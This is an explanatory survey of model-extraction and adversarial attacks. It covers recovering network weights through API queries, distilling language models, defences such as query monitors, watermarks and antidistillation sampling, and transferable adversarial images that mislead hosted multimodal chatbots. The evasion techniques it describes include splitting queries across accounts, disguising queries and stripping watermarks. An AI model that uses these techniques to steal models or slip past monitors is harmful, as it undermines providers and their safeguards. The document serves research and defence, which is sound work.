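Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, extracted networks with one hidden layer using only the API's ordinary answers. Earlier work had assumed that the API also returned gradients. The target networks recognised handwritten digits and had between 12,500 and 100,000 weights. The attack took between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries, and even the copies of the largest networks disagreed with the originals on only about 2 of 10,000 test images.

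Deeper networks are harder to extract because the attacker controls only the input to the first layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher and recovers them one layer at a time. The attacker finds kinks from all the layers mixed together, but can identify those from the first layer because two kinks from the same first-layer neuron yield matching weights. Kinks from deeper layers yield inconsistent weights, which the attacker can discard. Once the attacker knows the first layer, it can compute that layer's output and start on the second. Small errors grow from layer to layer, so the attack refines each layer before moving on. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which was enough to ruin the recovery of the third.

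The table compares the two attacks. The last column gives the largest difference between the copy's outputs and the original's, excluding at most one input in a billion.

| Attack | Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 28 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 0.00000001 |
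| Carlini and colleagues | 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first row shows that a copy can agree with the original on almost every test image and still be far off on unusual inputs, so agreement on test images is not enough to measure success. The three million queries in the second row would have cost about $300 at the price Amazon charged in 2016.

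### From hours to centuries, and back

This attack didn't scale to wide layers because, in general, Carlini and colleagues had to find the signs by trying every combination in a layer. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, but one of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, far more than any computer could try.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to determine each sign separately. Starting from a kink, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that affects the chosen neuron much more than the others, then nudges it the opposite way. The output usually moves further on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron blocks the change when it is off. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attack combines results from 200 kinks per neuron.

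They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million weights, trained to classify small colour photographs. Finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores. They demonstrated only the sign step at this size and relied on the techniques of Carlini and colleagues for the rest of the attack.

These attacks all need precise numerical outputs. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues listed returning only labels among several measures that would easily defeat their attack. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues presented the first attack that recovers an equivalent ReLU network from labels. The attack examines the boundary between two labels, which is made of flat pieces whose angles depend on which neurons are on.

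In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a faster label-only attack, which they described as polynomial, and reported recovering nearly a million weights from a network with four hidden layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed the polynomial claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, arguing that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the depth of the layer under attack. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) extracted whole networks from labels alone, but these had only 16 neurons in each of their four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

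### Defences that only watch the queries

Extraction queries often lie along straight lines or come in nearly identical pairs, so a provider might hope to spot them and cut off the client. Learning parity with noise, a problem from cryptography, shows why this could work in principle. The secret is a list of n bits. The client sends its own list of n bits and learns whether the number of positions where both lists have a one is odd, but the answer is occasionally wrong. Ozer and Yun explain that with random queries, the best known algorithm takes roughly 2^(n/log n) time. The problem is easy if the client can choose its queries. It sends a random list, then the same list with one bit flipped. If the answers differ, the secret has a one in that position, and a few repetitions deal with the noise.

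An attacker would therefore face a hard problem if the provider could force every client to send random-looking queries. But an attacker may be able to disguise chosen queries as random ones. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied how to learn a function while an untrusted party watches the queries, and noted that their results show limits of existing defences against extraction.

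In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer proved a limit on defences that run in a reasonable time and judge clients only by their queries. If such a defence lets honest clients use the model freely, it cannot also stop every efficient extraction attack on models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms given a great deal of time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

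The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still catch the attackers a service actually faces. Disguising an attack may also take extra queries, in which case a strict limit on each client's queries can make the attack impractical, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

Giving wrong answers on purpose does not help much either. According to *HE-OFT*, if a service answers incorrectly with a fixed probability ρ below one half, the number of queries needed for extraction rises by a factor of at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)², times a logarithmic term. With one wrong answer in ten, the factor is 12.5 before the logarithmic term. Honest clients would find that error rate intolerable, while an attacker could send more queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) similarly suggests that an owner may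 have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

Monitoring queries also conflicts with clients' privacy. Some services could compute on encrypted queries, which the provider cannot read and therefore cannot monitor. Carlini and colleagues add that this encryption does not protect the model, because the client still receives the answers.

### What the exact attacks require

The attack by Carlini and colleagues works when the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the network's raw output, computed with 64-bit precision. Few services offer all of this. For example, a service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 brightness levels per colour, so the attacker cannot make the tiny changes to the input that the attack depends on.

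Limits on the input can also hide neurons. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) notes that an attacker can usually query only part of the input space, where some neurons stay on or off and produce no kinks. The attacker cannot recover these neurons individually but has little need to, since a copy can behave correctly on the permitted inputs without them.

Researchers are working to remove the other conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a defence that trains networks to resist these attacks.

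If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no attack can work efficiently on every deep network. Ozer and Yun explain that a ReLU network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose answers no efficient observer can distinguish from random ones. This is consistent with the polynomial-time attack, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge can fail in unlucky cases. But owners train their networks to be accurate and have no particular reason to produce one that computes a pseudorandom function.

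Size is a larger obstacle in practice. Large language models have many thousands of times more weights than the network with 1.25 million, which classified only 52% of its test photographs correctly when the best models managed 99.5%. Language models also take text, which a client cannot change by a tiny amount, and use a different architecture, the transformer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues left both text and transformers as open problems, although outside researchers have since used linear algebra to recover one layer of a production language model through its API.

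## Laboratory tests: training a substitute on the API's answers

An attacker rarely needs the target's exact weights. For example, a company that wants to sell translations only needs a model that translates about as well as the target, and it can try to get one by training its own model on the API's answers. Because this doesn't require solving for the target's weights, the target's size and architecture matter much less than they do in the exact attacks. However, nothing guarantees a good copy, and researchers can only find out how good it is by experiment.

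### The copying loop

Juuti and colleagues describe this kind of copying as a loop:

1. The attacker gathers some starting inputs, such as ten photographs of each type of traffic sign.
2. It sends them to the API and records the answers.
3. It trains a substitute model on the inputs and answers.
4. It uses the substitute to create new inputs, sends those to the API, and trains again on everything it has collected.
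5. It repeats step 4 until the query budget runs out.

The attacker has the substitute's weights, so they can compute its gradients and use them to create new inputs. In a method Papernot and colleagues had published earlier, the attacker shifts every pixel of an image by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes the substitute less sure of the label. The new image tends to lie nearer the border between two classes, where the target's answer is most informative. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 102,400 after ten rounds.

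Juuti and colleagues found that images made this way can start to overlap after a few rounds and then add nothing new. Their version pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, which spreads the queries out.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A substitute has high accuracy if it does the task well, and high fidelity if it gives the same outputs as the target, including the wrong ones. *Navigating the Deep* notes that some extraction attacks aim only for accuracy. Suppose a target and its substitute each label 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. If they make their ten mistakes on different photographs, they disagree on 20. This substitute would suit a rival that wants to sell predictions, but not someone looking for the target's mistakes.

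Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Juuti and colleagues tried a neural-network attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts from random noise and uses no real images. Its copy agreed with the target more often than any other copy did on random noise, but only 6.3% of the time on real handwritten digits, which is no better than guessing.

### Experiments on image classifiers

The targets in *PRADA* were small networks that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and 43 types of German traffic sign with 95% accuracy. Every attack except the one by Tramèr and colleagues started with ten real images of each class. The table shows how well the copies agreed with the targets on real test images, with every class weighted equally.

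| Attack | Queries | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | About 100,000 | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Papernot and colleagues, real images only | 100 for digits, 430 for signs | 40.0% | 4.8% |
| Papernot and colleagues, full attack | About 100,000 | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| Juuti and colleagues, real images only | 100 for digits, 430 for signs | 82.9% | 32.0% |
| Juuti and colleagues, full attack | About 100,000 | 97.9% | 47.6% |

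Using 100 real images of digits, Juuti and colleagues doubled the substitute's agreement with the API's model just by searching for better training settings. The search runs on the attacker's own computer and needs no extra queries, so the provider can't detect it or charge for it.

Real images were far more useful to the attacker than artificial ones. With 50 real images of each sign, or 2,150 queries, a copy reached 47% agreement, about the same as the full attack in the last row, which used 110,880 queries. Randomly changing the colours of real images raised agreement on signs to 62.5%, although this did worse than the gradient methods on digits. An owner whose inputs are hard to obtain, such as a hospital with rare scans, is therefore better protected than one whose inputs are widely available online.

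Hiding the confidence values gave the model little protection. Substitutes trained on full confidence values agreed with the target at most three percentage points more often than those trained on labels alone. In the equation-solving attacks, by contrast, having only labels meant the attacker needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the architecture helped only if the attacker chose a substitute simpler than the target, which copied it less well and sometimes failed completely. Substitutes at least as complex as the target copied it well.

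In *PRADA*, both the target and substitute models started with random weights. Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, copied more complicated classifiers. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the attack's four test sets, which covered everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease. The attacker sends public images that need not relate to the target's task. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the attack takes thousands of queries, while later attacks that generate all their own images take millions.

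In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked whether such copying was a "real threat or boogeyman". They reproduced the Knockoff Nets results but also found limitations. According to the 2021 survey, the attack worked well even when the substitute had a different architecture, as long as both models started from pre-trained networks. Such a network has already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes from a large image collection before its owner adapts it to a narrower task. If the attacker starts from a similar network, much of the copy's ability comes from that network rather than from the API. Atli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a more realistic attacker can steal complex models and get past known defences.

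### Catching a copier by the spacing of its queries

Juuti and colleagues also built a detector, PRADA, that looks for a pattern across a client's queries instead of judging each query on its own. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest of the client's earlier queries that received the same label. An honest client's distances tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An attacker who shifts images by fixed steps produces many nearly identical distances, which show up as spikes.

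PRADA measures the fit to a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²).

Here x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the constants a₁ to aₙ are calculated from the values expected in a sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well. After about 100 queries, PRADA raises an alarm whenever W falls below a threshold the provider chose.

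On the digit model, the detector caught the two gradient attacks within 130 queries and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues after 5,560, with no false alarms on simulated honest clients. Before it was detected, the attacker had sent its 100 real digits, which were enough to train a copy that agreed with the original model 83% of the time.

PRADA did less well on traffic signs. At the strictest threshold that produced no false alarms, it missed the random-class attack that Juuti and colleagues had designed. With a higher threshold, it caught the attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms when a simulated client sent pictures of the same sign from decreasing distances, as a self-driving car would.

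An attacker can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself, and probably more, since they could not create suitable dummies. PRADA examines each client separately, so an attacker can evade it more easily by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

### Copying language models

An attacker who queries a language model usually receives only text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which Krishna and colleagues copied versions of BERT, an early language model, that classified text and answered questions. The copies performed nearly as well as the originals.

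Jiang also describes two well-known chatbots from 2023. Alpaca's developers trained a 7-billion-weight model on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers used 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, and rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. An overall quality rating is weak evidence that ability has transferred, because a copy that has picked up the target's confident tone and neat layout can seem more capable than it is.

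In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six ways of copying a language model under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and the substitute was an 8-billion-weight model from the same family. Each attack had 1,000 queries, and most attacks drew theirs from a pool of 80% real users' messages to chatbots and 20% exam-style questions.

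The accuracy column gives average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. The similarity column shows how close the copy's answers are in meaning to the target's on 3,000 other prompts. The similarity score is 1 for identical answers and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Attack | How the substitute learns | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
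| SODA | Also learns to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Trains on bare answers, without the surrounding text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Trains on answers to a few starting questions and many follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its own attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a second model that tells the two sets of answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

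The best attack depends on the measure. Model Leeching nearly matches the most accurate attack but ranks last on similarity, because its copy has learned to give answers but not to write them the way the target does. GAD has the lowest average accuracy but the highest score on school maths problems. More than half of the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats. The more elaborate training methods did not reliably beat SeqKD, the simplest.

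More queries did not reliably help either. When the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed at about 61%, but its similarity fell from 0.343 to 0.139 and its answers became much more repetitive. Model Leeching's accuracy dropped from 61.7% to 56.3%.

### How much the substitute already knew

An accuracy of 61% shows that the substitute learned from the target only if it scored lower before the attack. Liu and colleagues do not report that earlier score, but their training settings allow a good guess. SeqKD goes through the answers once and adjusts the substitute after every 32. With 100 queries it makes only three or four small adjustments, so the substitute's resulting score of 60.7% must be very close to its score before the attack. Accuracy was 61.1% with 1,000 queries and 60.7% with 10,000.

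By this calculation, the substitute started with nearly all of its accuracy and nearly all of its similarity to the target, which was already 0.343 after those few adjustments. Meta had trained both models and had already taught the smaller one to follow instructions, so a thousand more answers to mostly everyday questions added little.

Other experiments do show a large gain. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested their substitutes before and after training on answers from Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model with 397 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems rose from 43.6% to 73.4%. They used the base version, which Meta had not trained to answer questions, so some of the gain may come from learning how to set out a solution. In the October benchmark, the instruction-trained version scored 85% on these problems after SeqKD's light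 training, so an attacker who wanted a small model that was good at school maths could have done better by downloading one.

These results suggest that distillation benefits an attacker when the target can do something the substitute cannot and the attacker concentrates its queries on that skill, so they don't show that distillation is harmless.

### Spotting copiers among chatbot users

PRADA does not work well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied it in its original form and got alarms for 52% of honest clients and 49% of attackers. They proposed comparing whole batches of traffic instead. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes

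D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within past honest traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

D is close to zero if the new queries resemble past traffic. The provider sets the threshold by comparing batches of legitimate traffic with one another, which requires no examples of attacks.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches. It flagged 94% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were the attacker's, and 59% when a twentieth were. In one test, an attacker who chose more normal-looking queries lowered the detection rate at the one-twentieth share from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

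The detector depends on clean records of past traffic. When attackers' queries made up 5% of those records, it raised false alarms on 63% of honest batches. A provider that starts monitoring after a copying campaign has begun could easily have records like that.

The October benchmark included the same detector, with batches of 50 queries. It caught all of the QEDKS traffic, whose templates and follow-up questions look unusual, and none of the SeqKD traffic, which consists largely of real users' messages. SeqKD was at least as accurate as QEDKS in the comparison of attacks, so an attacker loses little by sending ordinary-looking questions. The benchmark's false-alarm rates are less informative because they were measured on only four honest batches, so PRADA's rate of 25% means that it flagged one batch.

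### Answers that teach badly

A provider can also alter its answers to make them less useful for training. Jiang tested nine such changes on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 prompts, using a smaller Qwen model as the substitute. The table gives the substitute's score on competition maths and the drop in the service's score on the same test.

| Change to the answers | Copy's score | Fall in the service's score |
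|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 24% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 13% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 84% |

Paraphrasing failed because a paraphrased correct solution is still correct. Wrong answers harmed honest clients more than they harmed the copy. Removing the reasoning was the only measure that made a large difference, and only in maths. On a programming test, the copy scored slightly higher without the reasoning, perhaps because a program already sets out its solution step by step.

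In the last row, the service's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though it had worked out its answers before the defence removed the reasoning. This suggests that the removal step lost or garbled many final answers. If so, the copy also trained on bad answers, and the experiment may overstate both how well hiding reasoning protects a model and how much it harms clients. A company that hides a separate reasoning trace but still returns a complete answer would not do its clients the same harm.

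A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, shifts those probabilities towards tokens that are likely to harm a model trained on the text. It estimates the harm using a small stand-in for the attacker's substitute. In the original tests, it cut the substitute's accuracy by about 40%, but it also cut the service's own accuracy by 20%.

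Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that such a figure means little without a description of the attacker. They specify how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and which options the API offers. The original tests assumed an attacker who sent each prompt once and trained on the answers.

The substitute regained much of its lost accuracy when the attacker cleaned up the collected text, which takes no extra queries. With at least twice as many queries as prompts, it regained almost all of the accuracy lost to the milder versions of the defence. An extra input option, which some commercial APIs offer, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy in every setting where the service stayed reasonably useful.

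Libon and colleagues also propose a fair minimum for the attacker's query budget. When a defence lowers the quality of answers, honest clients have to ask again after a wrong answer. The attacker will do the same, so a test should allow it at least as many attempts as an honest client would need. This rule makes it hard for a provider to benefit from giving worse answers, because every extra failure justifies a larger budget for the attacker.

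In the October benchmark, this family of defences had small and uneven effects. Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS copy from 63.3% to 59.8%, but changed the SeqKD and SODA copies by less than a percentage point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different ways in which the attacks use the answers. The amount of training could also explain it. QEDKS adjusted its substitute about 125 times, at ten times SeqKD's learning rate, while SeqKD made only about 31 adjustments and may have learned too little from the bad answers to be harmed much by them.

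### Watermarks and tests of descent

Some owners may settle for proving afterwards that a competitor copied their model. To watermark its text, a service uses a secret key to favour certain words slightly. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the pattern statistically. Owners hope that a model trained on the text will pick up the pattern too. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when watermarked text is only a small part of the training data.

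Three schemes of this kind did poorly in the October benchmark. One usually left no detectable trace in the copies. Another, called Radioactivity, uses a detector that computes a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance. The p-value was about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS copy trained on watermarked answers, and practically the same for a QEDKS copy trained on answers with no watermark. An owner who tested only the suspect model would have had apparently overwhelming proof to take to court, based on a pattern that had nothing to do with the watermark.

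The copies' light training may again partly explain why the watermarks left so little trace. It cannot explain the false match, which shows why a detector needs to be tested on models that were never exposed to the watermark.

An attacker can try to remove a watermark by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back before training. Both weakened the Radioactivity signal in a SeqKD copy, though that signal was never strong. Translation also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%. Paraphrasing lowered it by only two percentage points but more than halved the copy's similarity to the target.

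In a lineage test, which needs no watermark, the owner gives the same multiple-choice questions to its own model and the suspect model and counts how often their answers match. The benchmark used 508 questions and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights as the target.

| Model | Trained on the target's answers in the experiment? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
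| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained substitute | No | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |

Two of the three copies ranked lower in the test than every model not involved in the copying, including the substitute they started from. The comparison is a little unfair because the top two models come from the same developer as the target and probably had similar training. But a model that a competitor built without copying could also share public training data with the target, and a court would need to rule that out.

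### Spreading queries over many accounts

An attacker with hundreds of accounts can keep each one's traffic small and ordinary. Diao and colleagues designed a defence for this case that changes how the provider sets the random numbers a model uses to choose among possible answers. It does not require detecting the attacker. Normally every request gets fresh random numbers. The provider instead groups questions by meaning and counts how many from each group an account has asked. The group and the count together determine the random numbers.

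A client with one account notices nothing, because its count keeps rising and every answer uses new random numbers. But if an attacker uses 50 accounts and asks each one's first question about, say, dividing fractions, all 50 answers use the same random numbers and so are very similar. The attacker pays for 50 answers and learns little more than from one.

Diao and colleagues calculated how much the defence worsens a copy in a simplified case where the model takes no input. If K accounts each send T queries, the gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so with 50 accounts the gap is about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1).

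They then tested the full method on language models, giving the target each question in ten different wordings.

| Test | Substitute | Before training | Ordinary answers | Answers under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
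| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence reduced each substitute's gains by between a fifth and just under half. That is useful for a measure with no downside for ordinary clients, but every substitute still improved a good deal.

Ten wordings of the same question are also close to the ideal case for this defence. It weakens when an attacker asks about many subjects, because fewer of the questions fall into the same group. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also send all the similar questions through one account, or reword them so they fall into different groups. A research team that used many accounts for a large evaluation would get less varied answers even though it had done nothing wrong.

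### Small budgets and open targets

All the language-model experiments targeted open models. Researchers can control such a model completely, and copying it does not break a company's terms of service. But anyone can download an open model, so nobody needs the attack to get a copy. The models in the October benchmark date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's closed models.

The query budgets were also small. The largest was 10,000 queries in the benchmark and in Jiang's study, and about 21,000 in Libon and colleagues' study. Diao and colleagues used up to a million queries over 50 simulated accounts, but only with an image generator. A competitor could pay for many more queries and would adjust its training until the copy improved, whereas most of these experiments used one fixed recipe. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well a determined company could copy a model.

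In other ways, these tests make copying look easier than it is. No provider was checking identities, limiting traffic or closing accounts. In several experiments, the target and the substitute also came from the same developer, which Jiang warns may help the copy. Someone copying a closed commercial model usually has to start from another developer's model.

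## Laboratory comparisons: attackers with and without the weights

Researchers can measure how much protection hiding a model's weights gives by attacking the same model twice, once with the weights and once using only its answers. They have done this mostly for adversarial examples and membership inference. An attacker without the weights needs far more computation to make an adversarial example, but the example can be about as effective. Membership inference loses some accuracy without the weights, and researchers disagree about how much.

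An attacker with the weights can run any black-box attack by querying its own copy of the model instead of the API, so having the weights never makes an attacker weaker. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one in an experiment, the white-box attacker used a poor method.

### The gradient behind an adversarial example

A white-box attacker starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is that probability. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises it:

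x* = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The small linear classifier from earlier, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, gives the input (0, 0) a score of 0.5 and so a positive label. The gradient of the score is w, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The score falls by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the label flips. With more coordinates, each one can move less because the effects add up. If an image had 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, shifting each pixel by less than 0.001 would lower the score by the same 0.6.

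In a deep network, one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method uses this gradient to alter the image in a single step. Stronger white-box attacks compute many gradients to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. An attacker without the weights has to use a gradient from another model or estimate one from queries.

### Borrowing a gradient from a substitute

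Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained substitute models on the labels that hosted models returned. They used the substitutes' gradients to make adversarial examples, then sent those examples to the hosted models. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

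The targets were models the team had trained in its own accounts to recognise handwritten digits. The models got 92% to 95% of unaltered digits right.

| Service | Queries to train the substitute | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 800 | 88.94% |

Against MetaMind, the attackers began with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Starting from 150 real test images instead raised the success rate to 84.24%. The attack made large changes to the images, shifting each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 (ε) on a scale from 0 to 1, but people could still read the digits.

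The substitutes did not have to be good copies. The one trained from hand-drawn digits was right only 67% of the time. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least about as well as those from substitutes with 71%. But the attack works less often when it uses the substitute's gradient instead of the target's. The altered signs fooled the substitutes more than 98% of the time but the target only 64% to 69%.

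### When the borrowed gradient works better

Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit models that had gone through adversarial training, in which the owner adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. This time they compared attacks using the target's own gradient with attacks using a substitute model's.

| ε in the owner's training | ε in the attack | Success with the target's gradient | Success with a substitute's gradient |
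|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker did much better without the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. Training a model to withstand small changes to its inputs can flatten its output around the training images, so the gradient there doesn't reliably point towards the border with another class, even when that border is close. The substitute model has no such flat areas, and its gradient points towards the border.

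Another defence, defensive distillation, failed for a similar reason. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that distillation first seemed to cut the success rate of gradient attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. When attackers computed the gradient from the model's logits instead of its probabilities, their success rate returned to almost 100%.

These results show why confidentiality alone is a weak defence. Hiding the weights hides the gradient, but attackers can find the directions in which a model is sensitive by other means. Training against larger changes protected the model in the third row much better, and both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time. That protection does not depend on secrecy, although it weakened when the attacker used changes larger than those in training.

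### Attacks on current hosted models

In some newer attacks, the attacker prepares without using the API. These attacks target multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Many of these models use an encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and good encoders such as CLIP are public.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters an image until several public encoders represent it much like a different image of the attacker's choice. The attack varies the brightness and colour balance during this process so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), the researchers queried the hosted models only after they had finished the altered images, so a provider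 that looks for suspicious series of queries would have nothing to detect during the preparation.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used public CLIP models to alter a picture of a woman so that it would match a picture of a man. Shown the original and altered pictures side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 insisted that they showed different people. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking made the same kind of mistake.

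Measured success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one test required a similarity score of at least 0.8 between the model's response and the attacker's target. By that standard, the M-Attack-v2 attack succeeded 39.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 23.5% on Claude 4.7 and 5.5% on GPT-5.4. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also reports that success falls as the standard gets stricter, and that a response can mention the attacker's target while keeping details of the original image. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests with the hosted models' weights, so nobody has measured how much keeping the weights secret lowers the success rates.

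### Estimating the gradient from confidence values

If no other model's gradient transfers well, an attacker can estimate the target's own gradient. *ZOO* (2017) describes the direct way to do this, which is to raise and lower one pixel value slightly and compare the results:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Here f is a loss that the attacker calculates from the confidence values, eᵢ changes only the i-th input value, and h is 0.0001. Each input value requires two queries. Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

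ZOO saves work by updating small batches of values and by searching for coarse patterns that it then enlarges to fit the image. Its developers found it as effective as a leading white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, though slower.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper estimate. They changed all the values at once, adding a random pattern u to the image and then subtracting it. If adding the pattern makes the wrong label more likely and subtracting it makes that label less likely, the gradient points partly along u. Averaging over n random patterns gives

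g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × the sum of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the label the attacker wants and σ sets the size of the patterns.

They attacked Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, trying to make it give each image a particular wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. The last column uses the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at the time, ignoring its free allowance.

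| What the API returns | Success | Median queries per image | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
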